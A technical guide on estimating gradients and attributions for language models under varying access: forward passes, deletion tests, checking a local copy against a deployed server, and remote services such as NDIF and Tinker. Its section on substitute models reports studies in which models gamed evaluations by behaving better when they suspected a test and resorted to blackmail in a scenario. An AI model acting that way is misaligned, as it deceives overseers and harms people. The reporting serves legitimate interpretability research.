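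Forward passes can also replace gradients in part of training-data attribution. For each query, *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) uses a finite difference to measure how fast a model's behaviour changes as its weights move in the direction that training on a given example would move them. Finding that direction for each example still normally takes gradients. A developer could compute these directions once for a few suspect datasets and let an auditor test any number of behaviours against them.

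### Forward-mode differentiation

Forward-mode differentiation computes the rate of change along one direction exactly, without a step size. The forward pass computes each intermediate value together with its rate of change. For the earlier function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the pass for x₁ starts with rate 1 for x₁ and rate 0 for x₂. The three terms then have rates 0.5, 5 and 0, so y has rate 5.5. A second pass, starting with rates 0 and 1, gives 1.716 for x₂, whereas a single backward pass gives both rates.

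Forward-mode differentiation doesn't store intermediate results for a backward pass, so it needs only about twice the memory of an ordinary evaluation, according to *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025). A pass along one direction takes at most 2.5 times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass and gives the rate at which every output changes along that direction. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used this to score every token in a batch of training text at once by how much learning from it would raise the model's reward.

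The obstacle to using forward mode is the software. *Channel Match* (2026) explains that FlashAttention, a widely used fast attention kernel, returns its output but not the rates of change that forward mode needs. PyTorch's plain attention does support forward mode, and *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) found it sufficient for training image generators. But it stores a score for every pair of tokens, which takes too much memory for long texts. Chen and colleagues wrote their own attention kernel to run forward mode on Qwen3 and OLMo3 models. Even with good kernels, forward mode typically makes attention take about three times as long, according to *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025).

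Forward mode doesn't avoid rounding errors either. On two image models, *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) found much larger bfloat errors in the derivatives than in the outputs.

Anyone who can change a model's kernels can usually run a backward pass on a copy of the model, and the backward pass is better for most questions. Forward mode makes sense when measuring how one direction affects many outputs, or when the prompt is so long that the activations needed for a backward pass don't fit in memory. With only steering access, the central difference is the practical choice.

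### When only log-probabilities are available

Without access to activations, the researcher can change only the text. The simplest test is to delete one passage from the prompt and measure the change in the log-probability of a fixed answer. Testing 40 passages this way takes 41 forward passes, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. The interface has to score an answer that the researcher supplies. If it returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, the researcher can test only those tokens, which may still be enough to compare "Sorry" with "Sure" as the first word.

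Deleting a passage measures the effect of a real change to the prompt, but it can miss a passage that matters. If two emails both reveal that the user is a doctor, deleting only one may not change the output. Deletion can also leave the text disjointed, which may itself change the output. Replacing the passage with a neutral one of similar length helps, as does trying two or three replacements.

Shapley values, from game theory, deal with redundancy by averaging a passage's effect over every combination of the other passages. Liu and colleagues note that SHAP, the best-known method based on them, works with any model but needs approximation because the number of combinations grows so fast. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. An approximation that takes less compute is to delete a random half of the passages, repeat this a few hundred times with different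 halves, and fit a linear regression to the results.

For a very long prompt with one decisive passage, repeated halving is faster still. The researcher deletes half the text, checks whether the answer changes, and continues with the half that contains the passage. This finds one passage among 1,000 in about ten rounds, but it fails if the prompt repeats the decisive information.

### When only text is available

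Researchers can use the same deletions without log-probabilities, but they have to estimate each probability by sampling answers. If the true probability is p, the standard error after n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time with a passage and 50% without it. With 100 answers to each version, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so a 10-point effect could easily be chance. Detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 390 answers per version, and detecting a 1-point effect takes about 39,000.

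The same comparison takes far fewer forward passes with log-probabilities. If refusal depends on the first word, a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% changes the score difference between the two words by 0.41. With the TinyLlama rounding error from before, the noise in that change is about 0.05, so one pass on each version is enough. Access to even rough log-probabilities is therefore worth asking for.

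Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, removes most of the randomness but also hides any effect too small to change which token ranks first. Testing many passages also produces false positives. At the 5% level, 40 passages with no effect will produce two on average, so the researcher should repeat the test on whichever passages stand out, using new samples.

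Text alone doesn't show where in the model an effect arises. Researchers can use it to identify the email that caused a refusal, but not the layer or the attention head.

### Comparing the options and checking for noise

The table runs from the most access to the least. The steering methods also need the model's output scores.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
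| Forward mode, one direction | Weights and modified kernels | One pass, up to 2.5 times the usual computation | Rounding |
| Fine-tuning without gradients | Custom adapters and the loss on a given text | Two passes per step, often thousands of steps | Slow or unstable training |
| Central difference, one direction | Steering | Two passes | Rounding or curvature, depending on the step |
| Every entry in turn, d = 8,192 | Steering | 8,193 passes, or 16,384 with central differences | The same, for each entry |
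| 100 random directions, d = 8,192 | Steering | 200 passes | Cosine of only 0.11 |
| Deleting passages | Log-probabilities | One pass per passage, plus one | Redundant passages and broken text |
| Deleting passages | Text only | About 390 answers per version for a 10-point effect | Sampling |

A noisy estimate looks just like a good one, so each study needs a few extra runs to tell them apart.

- **Measure the noise floor.** Run the unchanged prompt several times in different batches. Identical results don't prove that the noise is zero. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), about half of the disturbances in 16-bit scores were too small to register and rounded to exactly zero, but others moved a score by a full rounding step or more.
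- **Halve the step.** The rate should barely change. If it roughly doubles, the difference between the runs hasn't shrunk with the step and is probably noise. If it changes moderately and then settles as the step shrinks further, the first step was too large.
- **Steer along random directions of the same length.** A concept's rate means little if random directions often give rates as large.
- **Repeat the estimate with new random directions.** If each estimate has cosine c with the true gradient, two independent estimates have a cosine of about c² with each other. An agreement of 0.11 therefore implies an accuracy of about 0.33. With 100 directions at d = 8,192, the expected agreement is 0.012, hardly more than the 0.011 by which two unrelated vectors typically differ from a right angle. Repeating can't reveal an error that both estimates share, such as curvature, so it doesn't replace halving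 the step.

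## Computing gradients on a copy and checking it against the deployed model

Estimating a whole gradient with forward passes takes thousands of runs, so when a model's weights are public, it is usually easier to load a copy in training software and run a backward pass. Reinforcement learning already works this way. Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* describes a setup in which a vLLM server on four GPUs generates answers, while a trainer on four other GPUs runs the backward pass on them and sends updated weights to the server. A gradient study can use the same setup without the weight updates. However, the server and the trainer rarely compute exactly the same function, and the gradient is of the trainer's function.

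### Why the same weights give different results

Some differences come from the model's input rather than its arithmetic. More than one sequence of tokens can spell the same text, so a researcher who saves the server's answer as text and tokenises it again may give the copy a different sequence than the server produced. Using the token IDs, which vLLM can return, avoids this. The chat template, which adds the markers between the user's turns and the model's, can also differ between programs.

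The copy also needs to match the deployed model's rounding. According to vLLM, the NVFP4 version of Inkling rounds only the routed experts. Everything else stays in BF16, including the attention weights and the two experts in each layer that process every token. A copy loaded from the BF16 files would therefore match the deployed model's attention weights but not its routed experts. Researchers can avoid this by loading the NVFP4 files and converting them to 16 bits, which keeps the rounded values. A server may also store its key-value cache in eight bits, in which case the copy would have to round its cache the same way.

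Even when the weights and number format are identical, the order of additions can change a model's outputs. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Real kernels usually keep running totals at higher precision, so each error is much smaller, but a forward pass contains billions of additions. Training software and servers use different kernels, which may add numbers in different orders, and a server's kernels may also change the order when the batch size changes.

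In a mixture of experts, these errors can also change which expert is selected when two have nearly equal scores, which changes the input to every later layer. There are many chances for this in Inkling, which selects six of 256 routed experts in each of 66 layers, or 396 per token.

### How large are the gaps?

In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Transformers with vLLM on a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model (one without experts). Both programs used the same weights in bfloat. The researchers compared log-probabilities for the 256 most likely tokens at 6,000 positions.

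| Gap between the two programs | Dense (Qwen1.5-14B) | Mixture of experts (Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Exceeded by 1% of tokens | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Exceeded by 0.1% of tokens | 0.31 | 2.06 |
| Share of gaps above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |

Suppose a study measures the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure". If the errors in the two scores are independent, the typical error in the difference is √2 × 0.079 = 0.11 for the dense model and 0.48 for the mixture of experts. A rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% changes the difference by 0.41, so on the mixture of experts, switching software can change the difference as much as the effect under study does.

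Yu and colleagues link much of the extra error to routing. The two programs chose different experts in 3.7 of 24 layers on average, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Gaps were almost twice as wide where routing differed in seven or more layers as where it agreed in all of them. But even where routing agreed in every layer, the standard deviation was 0.24, three times the dense model's. One possible reason is that earlier tokens had gone through different experts, which would change the keys and values that later tokens attend to.

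The serving and training software can also favor different next tokens when running a dense model. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a server running Qwen3-8B began a sentence with "The problem states that". The training software gave almost the same log-probabilities for most of the sentence, but it gave a colon and a line break a higher probability than "that".

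These figures don't measure the error in a gradient, because two functions can differ by a constant and have the same gradient, or agree at one point and have different slopes there. The same paper tests this more directly. A reinforcement-learning update should make tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from bad answers less likely. In the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on answers from a mismatched server, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way. No tokens did when the engine matched the trainer bit for bit. Many of the wrong moves were probably tiny, since one update hardly changes the weights, but the result is still a reason not to trust the sign of a small predicted effect.

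### Gradients through rounded numbers

Four-bit formats store weights in blocks that share a scale. In NVFP4, each weight is the scale multiplied by 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. With a scale of 0.01, an original weight of 0.024 rounds to 0.02.

For gradients with respect to activations, the copy only has to use the rounded weight. If y = wx and the rounded weight is 0.02, the gradient of y with respect to x is exactly 0.02. A copy with the original weight of 0.024 would give a gradient of 0.024, which is 20% too high.

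Suppose the server also rounds the activation x to the same levels before multiplying. An entry of 2.4 becomes 2. Raising it to 2.45 still gives 2, but raising it to 2.6 gives 3. The slope of the rounding is therefore zero except at the jumps. The usual remedy is the straight-through approximation, which keeps the rounded value in the forward pass but treats the slope as one in the backward pass.

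The approximation assumes that the jumps average out. If an entry is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3, a rise of 0.2 carries it over the jump at 2.5 one time in five. Each crossing adds 1, so the average change is 0.2, which matches a rate of 1. Steering changes thousands of entries at once, so the jumps come reasonably close to averaging out. Straight-through gradients are least reliable for studies of individual neurons, because the jumps don't average out when only one neuron is changed.

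The assumption also fails at the top of the range. If the scale is fixed in advance, any entry above 6 is rounded to 6, however large it gets. If the server instead sets the scale from the largest entry in each block, changing that entry also changes how all the others in the block are rounded. The backward pass usually ignores this effect.

Questions about training data require a different copy, one with the weights that training produced before any rounding, because influence functions estimate how training shaped those weights. If a behaviour appears only in the rounded model, rounding helped cause it, and no ranking of training passages can fully explain it. An exception is a model trained with rounding in the loop, as in the reinforcement-learning method of *QaRL* (2026), because training then shaped the rounded model itself.

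### Reducing the mismatch

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes the server consistent with itself, but a copy that uses other kernels will still differ from it. Exact agreement requires both programs to run the same kernels and the same model code. VeXact, the matched engine in the test above, does this.

In reinforcement learning, the benefit can be large. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, the training reward with an ordinary vLLM server fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the run with VeXact reached 0.753. Errors built up over hundreds of updates, so the result overstates the danger for a single attribution study. Optimising steering vectors or prompts on a copy is closer to the reinforcement-learning case. Every step follows the copy's gradient, so the result can depend on quirks of the copy's arithmetic that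 the server doesn't share.

Routing replay, which makes the copy use the experts that the server chose, is worth using for any mixture-of-experts model. The record of those choices should cover the whole prompt as well as the answer. In Yu and colleagues' data, the two programs had chosen the same experts throughout the preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens. Yu and colleagues didn't test replay, so their measurements don't show how much of the gap it would remove.

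Another remedy is to run both programs in FP16, a 16-bit format whose rounding errors are about an eighth of bfloat16's. Many published reinforcement-learning methods instead give less weight to tokens on which the two programs disagree. This can stabilise training, but it doesn't correct the gradient for any one answer.

Changing the server's settings can bring it closer to the copy, which helps in tracking down a fault. For example, Hugging Face documents one setting that makes vLLM run the Transformers library's model code and another that turns off CUDA graphs. But unless the provider serves users with the same settings, the reconfigured server is a second copy, and agreement with it is little evidence about the deployed model.

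### Checking the copy

A check should use text similar to the study's own, including in length. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute, because two programs can get the same number of questions right while differing on individual tokens. They can also agree on short texts but differ on long ones. On tests of finding a fact in a long document, vLLM matched the score of Inkling's reference software exactly up to 221,000 tokens but scored ten points lower at 878,000, where results also varied more from run to run.

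The researcher first checks that the copy and the deployed model use identical token IDs for the same text. The researcher then has the server score the same texts twice in different batches to measure how much its scores vary, since no copy can be expected to match the server more closely than that.

Next comes the comparison of token scores. Plain log-probabilities can hide a mismatch, because when a model is nearly certain of a token, both programs give a value close to zero. In Yu and colleagues' data for the mixture of experts, 29% of tokens had a probability above 0.999. Log-odds avoid the problem:

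log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A shift of 0.3 in log-odds changes the log-probability by 0.14 when p is 0.5, but by only 0.0003 when p is 0.999. Yu and colleagues found that the typical shift in log-odds was similar at all levels of confidence, so the same limit can apply to every token. Tokens whose probability rounds to exactly 1 have no finite log-odds and must be left out.

For a mixture of experts, the researcher also compares which experts the copy and the server choose. Rounding errors make complete agreement unrealistic, but they should mostly swap experts whose scores nearly tie. If the choices often differ when the scores are far apart, something larger than rounding is wrong. Once the routing passes this check, the copy should replay the server's choices before it computes any gradients.

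The last test is of the gradient itself. Let g be the copy's gradient at one layer and token position. Steering the server a small step each way along g and taking the central difference gives a rate, which the researcher divides by the length of g:

ratio = measured rate / |g| = (|g′| / |g|) × cos θ

Here g′ is the server's own gradient, which nobody can see, and θ is the angle between g and g′. A perfect copy would give a ratio of 1. But a longer g′ at an angle to g could give the same ratio, so the researcher should repeat the test on about 20 other directions, such as vectors for concepts in the study. Random directions would not work, because in a space of 8,192 dimensions the rate along a typical one is about a ninetieth of the rate along g, too small to detect above the noise.

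| Check | Suggested pass mark | What a failure suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token numbers | Identical | A different template or tokeniser, or a missing system prompt |
| Log-odds, dense model | 99% of gaps within 0.35 | Large gaps everywhere: wrong weights or number format. Gaps that grow along the text: the cache or the handling of long prompts |
| Log-odds, mixture of experts | 99% of gaps within 1.1 | The same, or different routing if a few tokens have very large gaps |
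| Routing | Most disagreements at near-ties | Wrong weights or number format |
| Steering along g | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 | A faulty backward pass, or a copy that responds differently |
| Steering along 20 other directions | The right sign for every effect above three times the noise | The copy's gradient misses something that matters on the server |

The log-odds limits are close to what Yu and colleagues measured on about 12 million tokens per model. Those measurements come from one pair of older models, so the limits are only a starting point. The limit for mixtures of experts is loose enough to let a modest fault through, so the steering test matters more for those models. The pass marks for steering are a matter of judgement. If the signs were random, all 20 would be correct about once in a million tries.

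When the scores match but the steering test fails, the researcher should steer the copy in the same way. If the copy's measured rate also differs from the rate its gradient predicts, the step is too large or the backward pass is wrong, perhaps because of a straight-through approximation or a missing exchange between GPUs. If the copy's measured rate matches the prediction and the server's doesn't, the two respond differently to the same change. The researcher can still use the copy to find candidate components to patch on the server, but not to rule any out.

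Little of this takes long. Yu and colleagues' comparison of 6,000 positions, routing included, took about eight minutes on four A100 GPUs.

### Substitutes for closed models

When the weights are closed, an outsider has to study a substitute model. Vectors and locations found in the substitute don't carry over to the deployed model, because each model learns its own internal coordinates. A direction at layer 40 of one model has no particular meaning at layer 40 of another. At best, a finding about behaviour carries over, such as which details of a scenario lead a model to treat it as a test.

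The best open-weight models aren't far behind closed models in ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A researcher who needs a substitute with a certain skill can therefore often find one, but the evidence is less encouraging for finding one that behaves like the deployed model.

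Small substitutes can lack the behaviour altogether. Read and colleagues (2026), also at AISI, found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed evaluations by behaving better when it thought it was being tested. They found that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, showed evaluation awareness but resorted to blackmail about as often whether or not it mentioned a test. They did not find either pattern in smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter model might therefore not show the evaluation gaming that a gradient study was meant to explain.

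*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B. But models of this size or smaller seldom mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six models with up to 49 billion parameters. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and at most 0.2% showed explicit signs. A mid-sized substitute therefore seems adequate for studying how a model represents a test, but not for studying how a larger model acts when it recognizes one.

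Choosing a substitute of the right size isn't enough either, because models differ in test awareness and in how it affects their safety behaviour. In an evaluation by the Singapore lab Neo Research, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 scored 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed test awareness directly in several open models and found that the effect on safety behaviour differed from model to model.

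The closest thing to a direct transfer test is a steering method that was tried on two models. Anthropic steered a Claude model away from recognising tests, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Random control vectors had much smaller effects, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. That suggested the change came from evaluation awareness rather than from steering itself. AISI then tried the approach on GLM-5. A vector built from sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary.

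This could mean steering is more precise in Claude than in GLM-5. But Anthropic used a broad set of automated audits while AISI used one blackmail scenario, and a random vector may be a weaker control than one built from real sentences. Anyone with access to Claude's activations could settle this by testing the bookshelf vector in Claude. Until then, the result is a reason to rerun the controls on each model and to have some doubt about the Claude finding.

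Researchers can also build a substitute. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment, so its code showed whether it was treating a prompt as a test. Because researchers know what they trained into the substitute, they can use it to test whether a gradient method works. Such a model's behaviour is not evidence that a closed model behaves the same way.

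Findings from a substitute are most useful when they can be tested on the closed model. If gradients on GLM-5 show that an implausible company name does most to make the model treat a prompt as a possible test, a researcher can swap the name in the closed model's prompt and compare the answers, using only text. If the prediction holds, researchers have some reason to trust the substitute on this question. The prediction is more likely to hold if two unrelated model families have already given the same finding.

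### What a copy of the weights leaves out

Even perfect weights are only part of what answers users. A provider may add any of the following.

- Hidden instructions and tool descriptions in the system prompt. Without them, the copy is answering a different prompt.
- Filters that block a request or replace an answer. If the copy gives a refusal almost no chance of appearing, the refusal may have come from a filter, and no gradient through the model will explain it.
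- Software that decides which model answers. vLLM's Semantic Router can choose between models and reuse stored answers to similar questions, so some replies may not come from the expected model at all.
- Adapters. One server can offer dozens of fine-tuned models that share most of their weights, and a copy of the shared weights lacks what the fine-tuning added.

Providers can also change the weights, the number format or the server software without changing the model's name. To catch this, a researcher can store the server's token scores for a few hundred fixed texts when the copy passes its checks, then score those texts again before each session. If the scores differ by more than the server's usual noise, the researcher has to recheck the copy and shouldn't pool results from before and after the change.

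## Computing gradients through a remote service

Running a backward pass on a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes several data-centre GPUs and someone who can split the model across them. Many researchers study weaker models instead. The developers of NDIF surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, although much better open-weight models were available. A remote service can run the copy for the researcher, but some services compute gradients without returning them, so the studies a service supports depend on what it returns.

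### What the service returns

The table gives the amount of data for Llama 3.3 70B and a text of 1,000 tokens.

| What the user receives | Size | Methods it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trained LoRA adapter, rank 32 | 0.8 GB, whatever the length of the text | Fine-tuning tests for hidden capability |
| A loss, or the log-probability of each token | 4 bytes, or 4 KB | Deleting passages and measuring the change |
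| The gradient of the residual stream | 16 MB for one layer, 1.3 GB for all 80 | Attribution patching, optimised steering vectors, fitting a Jacobian lens |
| The gradient of all the weights | 140 GB | Influence functions |

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to each weight matrix W, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The adapter's size depends on r, which is called the rank. At rank 32, the adapters for all seven matrices in each of Llama's layers have 414 million weights in total. The residual-stream gradient takes up 16 MB, with one 16-bit number for each of 8,192 entries at each of 1,000 positions.

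The last two rows are more closely related than their sizes suggest. A matrix's weight gradient is the product of its input and the gradient of its output, summed over the tokens, so a user who receives both for every matrix can compute the weight gradient locally. For Llama 3.3 70B, the inputs and output gradients take about 22 MB per token, which makes them a smaller download than the weight gradient itself for any text shorter than about 6,400 tokens.

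If the service runs the user's own code next to the model, as NDIF does, the user can also reduce the gradients to a few scores before the service sends anything back.

### How NNsight sends an experiment to NDIF

NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's internals. NDIF, which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre in Illinois, runs NNsight experiments on models it hosts. A request goes through four steps.

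1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a block that begins `with model.trace(...)`. NNsight captures the code instead of running it on the spot. The researcher's computer holds only an outline of the model, without its weights.
2. If the researcher adds `remote=True`, NNsight sends the code to NDIF, which checks the user's key and puts the request in the queue for that model.
3. NDIF runs the model with the code attached. When the code asks for a layer's output, it waits until the model has computed it, reads or changes the value, and lets the forward pass continue.
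4. NDIF sends back the values that the code marked with `.save()` and discards the rest.

To get a gradient, the researcher turns on gradient recording for an activation, computes a single output number, and opens a second block that begins `with loss.backward()`. The gradient is available only inside that block. The backward pass reaches the last layer first, so code that reads layer 10's gradient before layer 50's will fail. The code must also collect any activations it needs before the backward pass starts.

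A session bundles several runs into one request, and later runs can use values from earlier ones without a download. This helps most with methods that take many steps. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) shows a sample job that spends 2.3 seconds in the queue. At that rate, optimising a steering vector over 200 steps would involve nearly eight minutes of queueing with a separate request for each step, but only 2.3 seconds with a session. Fitting a Jacobian lens is less suited to a shared service, because ten prompts take over two hours of backward passes on a model that other people are waiting to use. Splitting the Jacobian's rows among many short requests would be more considerate.

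### Do gradients work remotely?

Sources disagree about whether gradients work on NDIF. According to Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, they don't work on NDIF or with vLLM. NDIF's own material contradicts the claim about NDIF. Its technical guide, published with NNsight 0.5.14 on 8 January 2026, has a section called "Gradients Remotely" in the chapter on remote execution, separate from the section on limitations. In *The loss is 0, but why the gradients are not 0?*, the blogger jasonrichdarmawan also describes code that multiplies gradients by steering vectors and runs through NDIF from a laptop. Smithery's sample code was probably written for an older version of the library, because it reads the gradient after the backward pass has ended, which the current version doesn't allow.

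Computing gradients remotely therefore almost certainly works, but a team should take ten minutes to confirm this on a small hosted model before designing a study around it.

NNsight probably does not support gradients on vLLM, as Smithery says. NDIF rewrote NNsight's vLLM support in version 0.5.13, released on 19 December 2025, and the example in the release notes collects activations, token scores and sampled tokens, but no gradients. The April 2026 copy of NNsight's guide doesn't add any. When vLLM has split a model across GPUs, NNsight gathers the pieces of an activation for the researcher's code and then splits the result again. A backward pass would have to reverse these steps as well as vLLM's own exchanges between GPUs. When planning a study, it is safest to assume that NNsight on vLLM offers inference-only access.

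### Sharing a model, and which ones are available

On an ordinary research cluster, each user reserves whole machines and loads a separate copy of the model, so setup time grows with the model's size. NDIF keeps a model loaded and lets many users send it short jobs. Some take a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, sends activations to the user's machine whenever an experiment needs them. The two systems were about equally fast at plain inference, but NDIF was much faster when experiments changed activations, because it runs the user's code where the model is instead of sending activations to the user.

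A copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* from June 2026 lists four language models. Llama 3.1 70B and 8B are "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 are "warm", which presumably means that NDIF has to load them first. The larger two are warm because NDIF's one machine can't hold both. It has eight H200 GPUs with about 1,130 GB of memory in total, while Llama 405B takes 810 GB at 16 bits and DeepSeek R1 takes about 670 GB at 8 bits.

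Each of the six smaller machines has four A40 GPUs, with 192 GB of memory in total. If NDIF runs the 70B model on one of them, the weights leave 52 GB free. The activations for a backward pass through all the layers, with frozen weights and no recomputation, take 13 GB for a 1,000-token prompt and 54 GB for a 4,096-token one. A study of long prompts could therefore run out of memory unless it records only the later layers.

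The choice of models is a bigger limitation for alignment research. All four date from January 2025 or earlier. The listed Llama models are pretrained versions, without the training that turns them into assistants, so they are of little use for studying refusals. NDIF can deploy other open models on request, including checkpoints saved partway through training. The command `nnsight.ndif_status()` shows which models are running. The service is free, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Researchers without either can run the same software on their own machines.

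### Tinker keeps the gradient on the server

Tinker is a training service from Thinking Machines, the company that made Inkling. The user writes the training loop on an ordinary computer, and the service does the heavy computation. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* describes three main calls:

- `forward_backward` takes the user's text and a loss. The server runs both passes and adds the resulting gradient to a running total.
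- `optim_step` updates the model using that total.
- `sample` generates text from the updated model.

The summed gradient stays on the server until `optim_step` uses it, so a user can build up one large update from many small batches. `forward_backward` returns the loss and the log-probability of each token. Tinker doesn't return gradients with respect to activations or weights.

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, which lets many training runs share the same GPUs, as Thinking Machines explained at its launch. The models range from one billion to over a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, and users can download what they train. Inkling became available on Tinker when it was released in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has used Tinker for reinforcement learning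 on Qwen3-32B, in work on controlling models that may not be trustworthy. The fine-tuning test for hidden capability would also run easily on Tinker.

Users can write their own loss functions, which is surprising for a service that returns no gradients. Fireworks AI, a company with a similar training interface, describes how this works:

1. The server runs a forward pass and sends back the log-probability of each token.
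2. The user's computer calculates the loss from these, along with the rate at which the loss changes with each log-probability.
3. The user's computer sends those rates to the server, which runs the backward pass through the model.

This is the chain rule with the two factors computed in different places:

rate of loss with a weight = Σ (rate of loss with log pᵢ) × (rate of log pᵢ with the weight), summed over the tokens i.

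One example in Thinking Machines' documentation squares each log-probability. If a token's log-probability is −2, its loss is 4, and the loss changes at a rate of −4 with respect to the log-probability. The server would get the same weight gradient from the simpler loss −4 × log p, so the user doesn't have to send it the original formula. Tinkex's *Custom Loss Training*, which documents an unofficial client for Tinker, describes the rates as "synthetic weights" for this reason. The method requires one extra forward pass.

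A custom loss can compare several candidate tokens at one position. An example from Thinking Machines trains on the relative probabilities of four possible answers, so a loss could also use the difference in log-probability between "Sorry" and "Sure". But the loss can't depend on activations, because the user's function doesn't receive them. A researcher testing whether a model can learn to evade a deception probe, for instance, can't include the probe's score in the loss.

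### Recovering a gradient from the adapter

Although Tinker returns no gradient, a user can probably work one out from the trained adapter. Tinker uses the standard optimiser AdamW and lets the user set its constants. With weight decay at zero, the first update to a weight with gradient g is

change = −(learning rate) × g / (|g| + ε).

The constant ε is normally tiny, so every weight moves by about the same amount and the change shows only the sign of that weight's gradient. If the user sets ε much larger than any gradient, each weight's change becomes proportional to its gradient. The user can then take one step, download the adapter and recover the gradient up to a known factor.

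In a standard LoRA adapter, B starts at zero and A starts with random values. After one step, B is therefore proportional to the gradient with respect to W, multiplied by the transpose of A. This product is a compressed version of the weight gradient, with 32 columns instead of thousands, much like the random projections used for influence functions. Comparing two training examples this way requires the same A for both.

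This method follows from the formulas and is not a documented feature. Clipping or a non-standard starting point would make the result inaccurate, so anyone relying on it should first check it against a gradient computed locally on a small model. The method takes a separate training step and download for every example, so it suits a few dozen suspicious texts but not a million.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

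With most fine-tuning services for closed models, the user uploads examples, and the provider decides how to train on them and keeps the adapter. The user can query the trained model and may also get a record of the training loss. This is less access than any row of the table describes.

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI offered fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google for several Gemini models, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Those models are old by late 2026 standards, and fine-tuning access to one version doesn't extend to its successors. Researchers should check the provider's current list for the exact model version before planning their work. If only an older version is available, using it has all the weaknesses of using a substitute model.

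This kind of service can be enough for the fine-tuning test for hidden capability. If it requires a minimum number of examples, the tester can repeat the same demonstration. There are two likely obstacles:

- Providers may screen training data for harmful content, and a demonstration of hacking is just what such a screen should catch. The test would then need an exemption for exactly the skills that matter most.
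- The provider controls the training. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the skill, or the training may have been too gentle to bring it out. Running the same job on a task where fine-tuning is known to help would show whether it has any effect at all.

### One study on each service

Suppose a researcher wants to know which layers lead Llama 3.1 70B from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the prompt about state capitals. The pretrained version is fine for this, because it only has to finish a sentence. On NDIF, the whole study fits in one session:

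1. Run the Dallas prompt and keep the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream at each position.
2. Run the Oakland prompt, keep the same vectors, and compute the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento".
3. Run a backward pass from that number and read the gradient of the residual stream just after each layer, starting from the last.
4. Compute the attribution-patching estimate for each layer and position.
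5. Save only these estimates.

For a 12-token prompt, this returns 960 scores, or about 4 KB. The gradients would take 16 MB, which is still a quick download. The difference starts to matter at 1,000 tokens, where the scores take 320 KB and the gradients 1.3 GB. The researcher can then patch the highest-scoring layers on NDIF with forward passes. The study covers only NDIF's copy of the model. If the question is about a company's chatbot built on Llama, the copy still has to pass the checks against the deployed version.

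A researcher can't finish this study with Tinker on any model. Tinker returns the log-probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento" after each prompt, so the researcher can replace words and see which ones affect the answer, but the activations stay on the server. The gradient recovered from an adapter differs from layer to layer, but it doesn't show which layer supplied the answer on this prompt. A large gradient in layer 40 means that a small change to that layer's weights would shift the answer, and a layer can easily have that property without supplying the answer, or the reverse.

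With a closed model's fine-tuning service, the researcher can't locate the mechanism inside the model but can still test for it. They could train the model to say that the capital of Texas is Houston, then give it the Dallas prompt. If it answers "Houston", it probably works out the state first and then looks up the capital, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to. If it still answers "Austin", it may have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or the training may have taught it only that one sentence. The researcher would also need to check that the model hadn't started answering "Houston" to every question about Texas.

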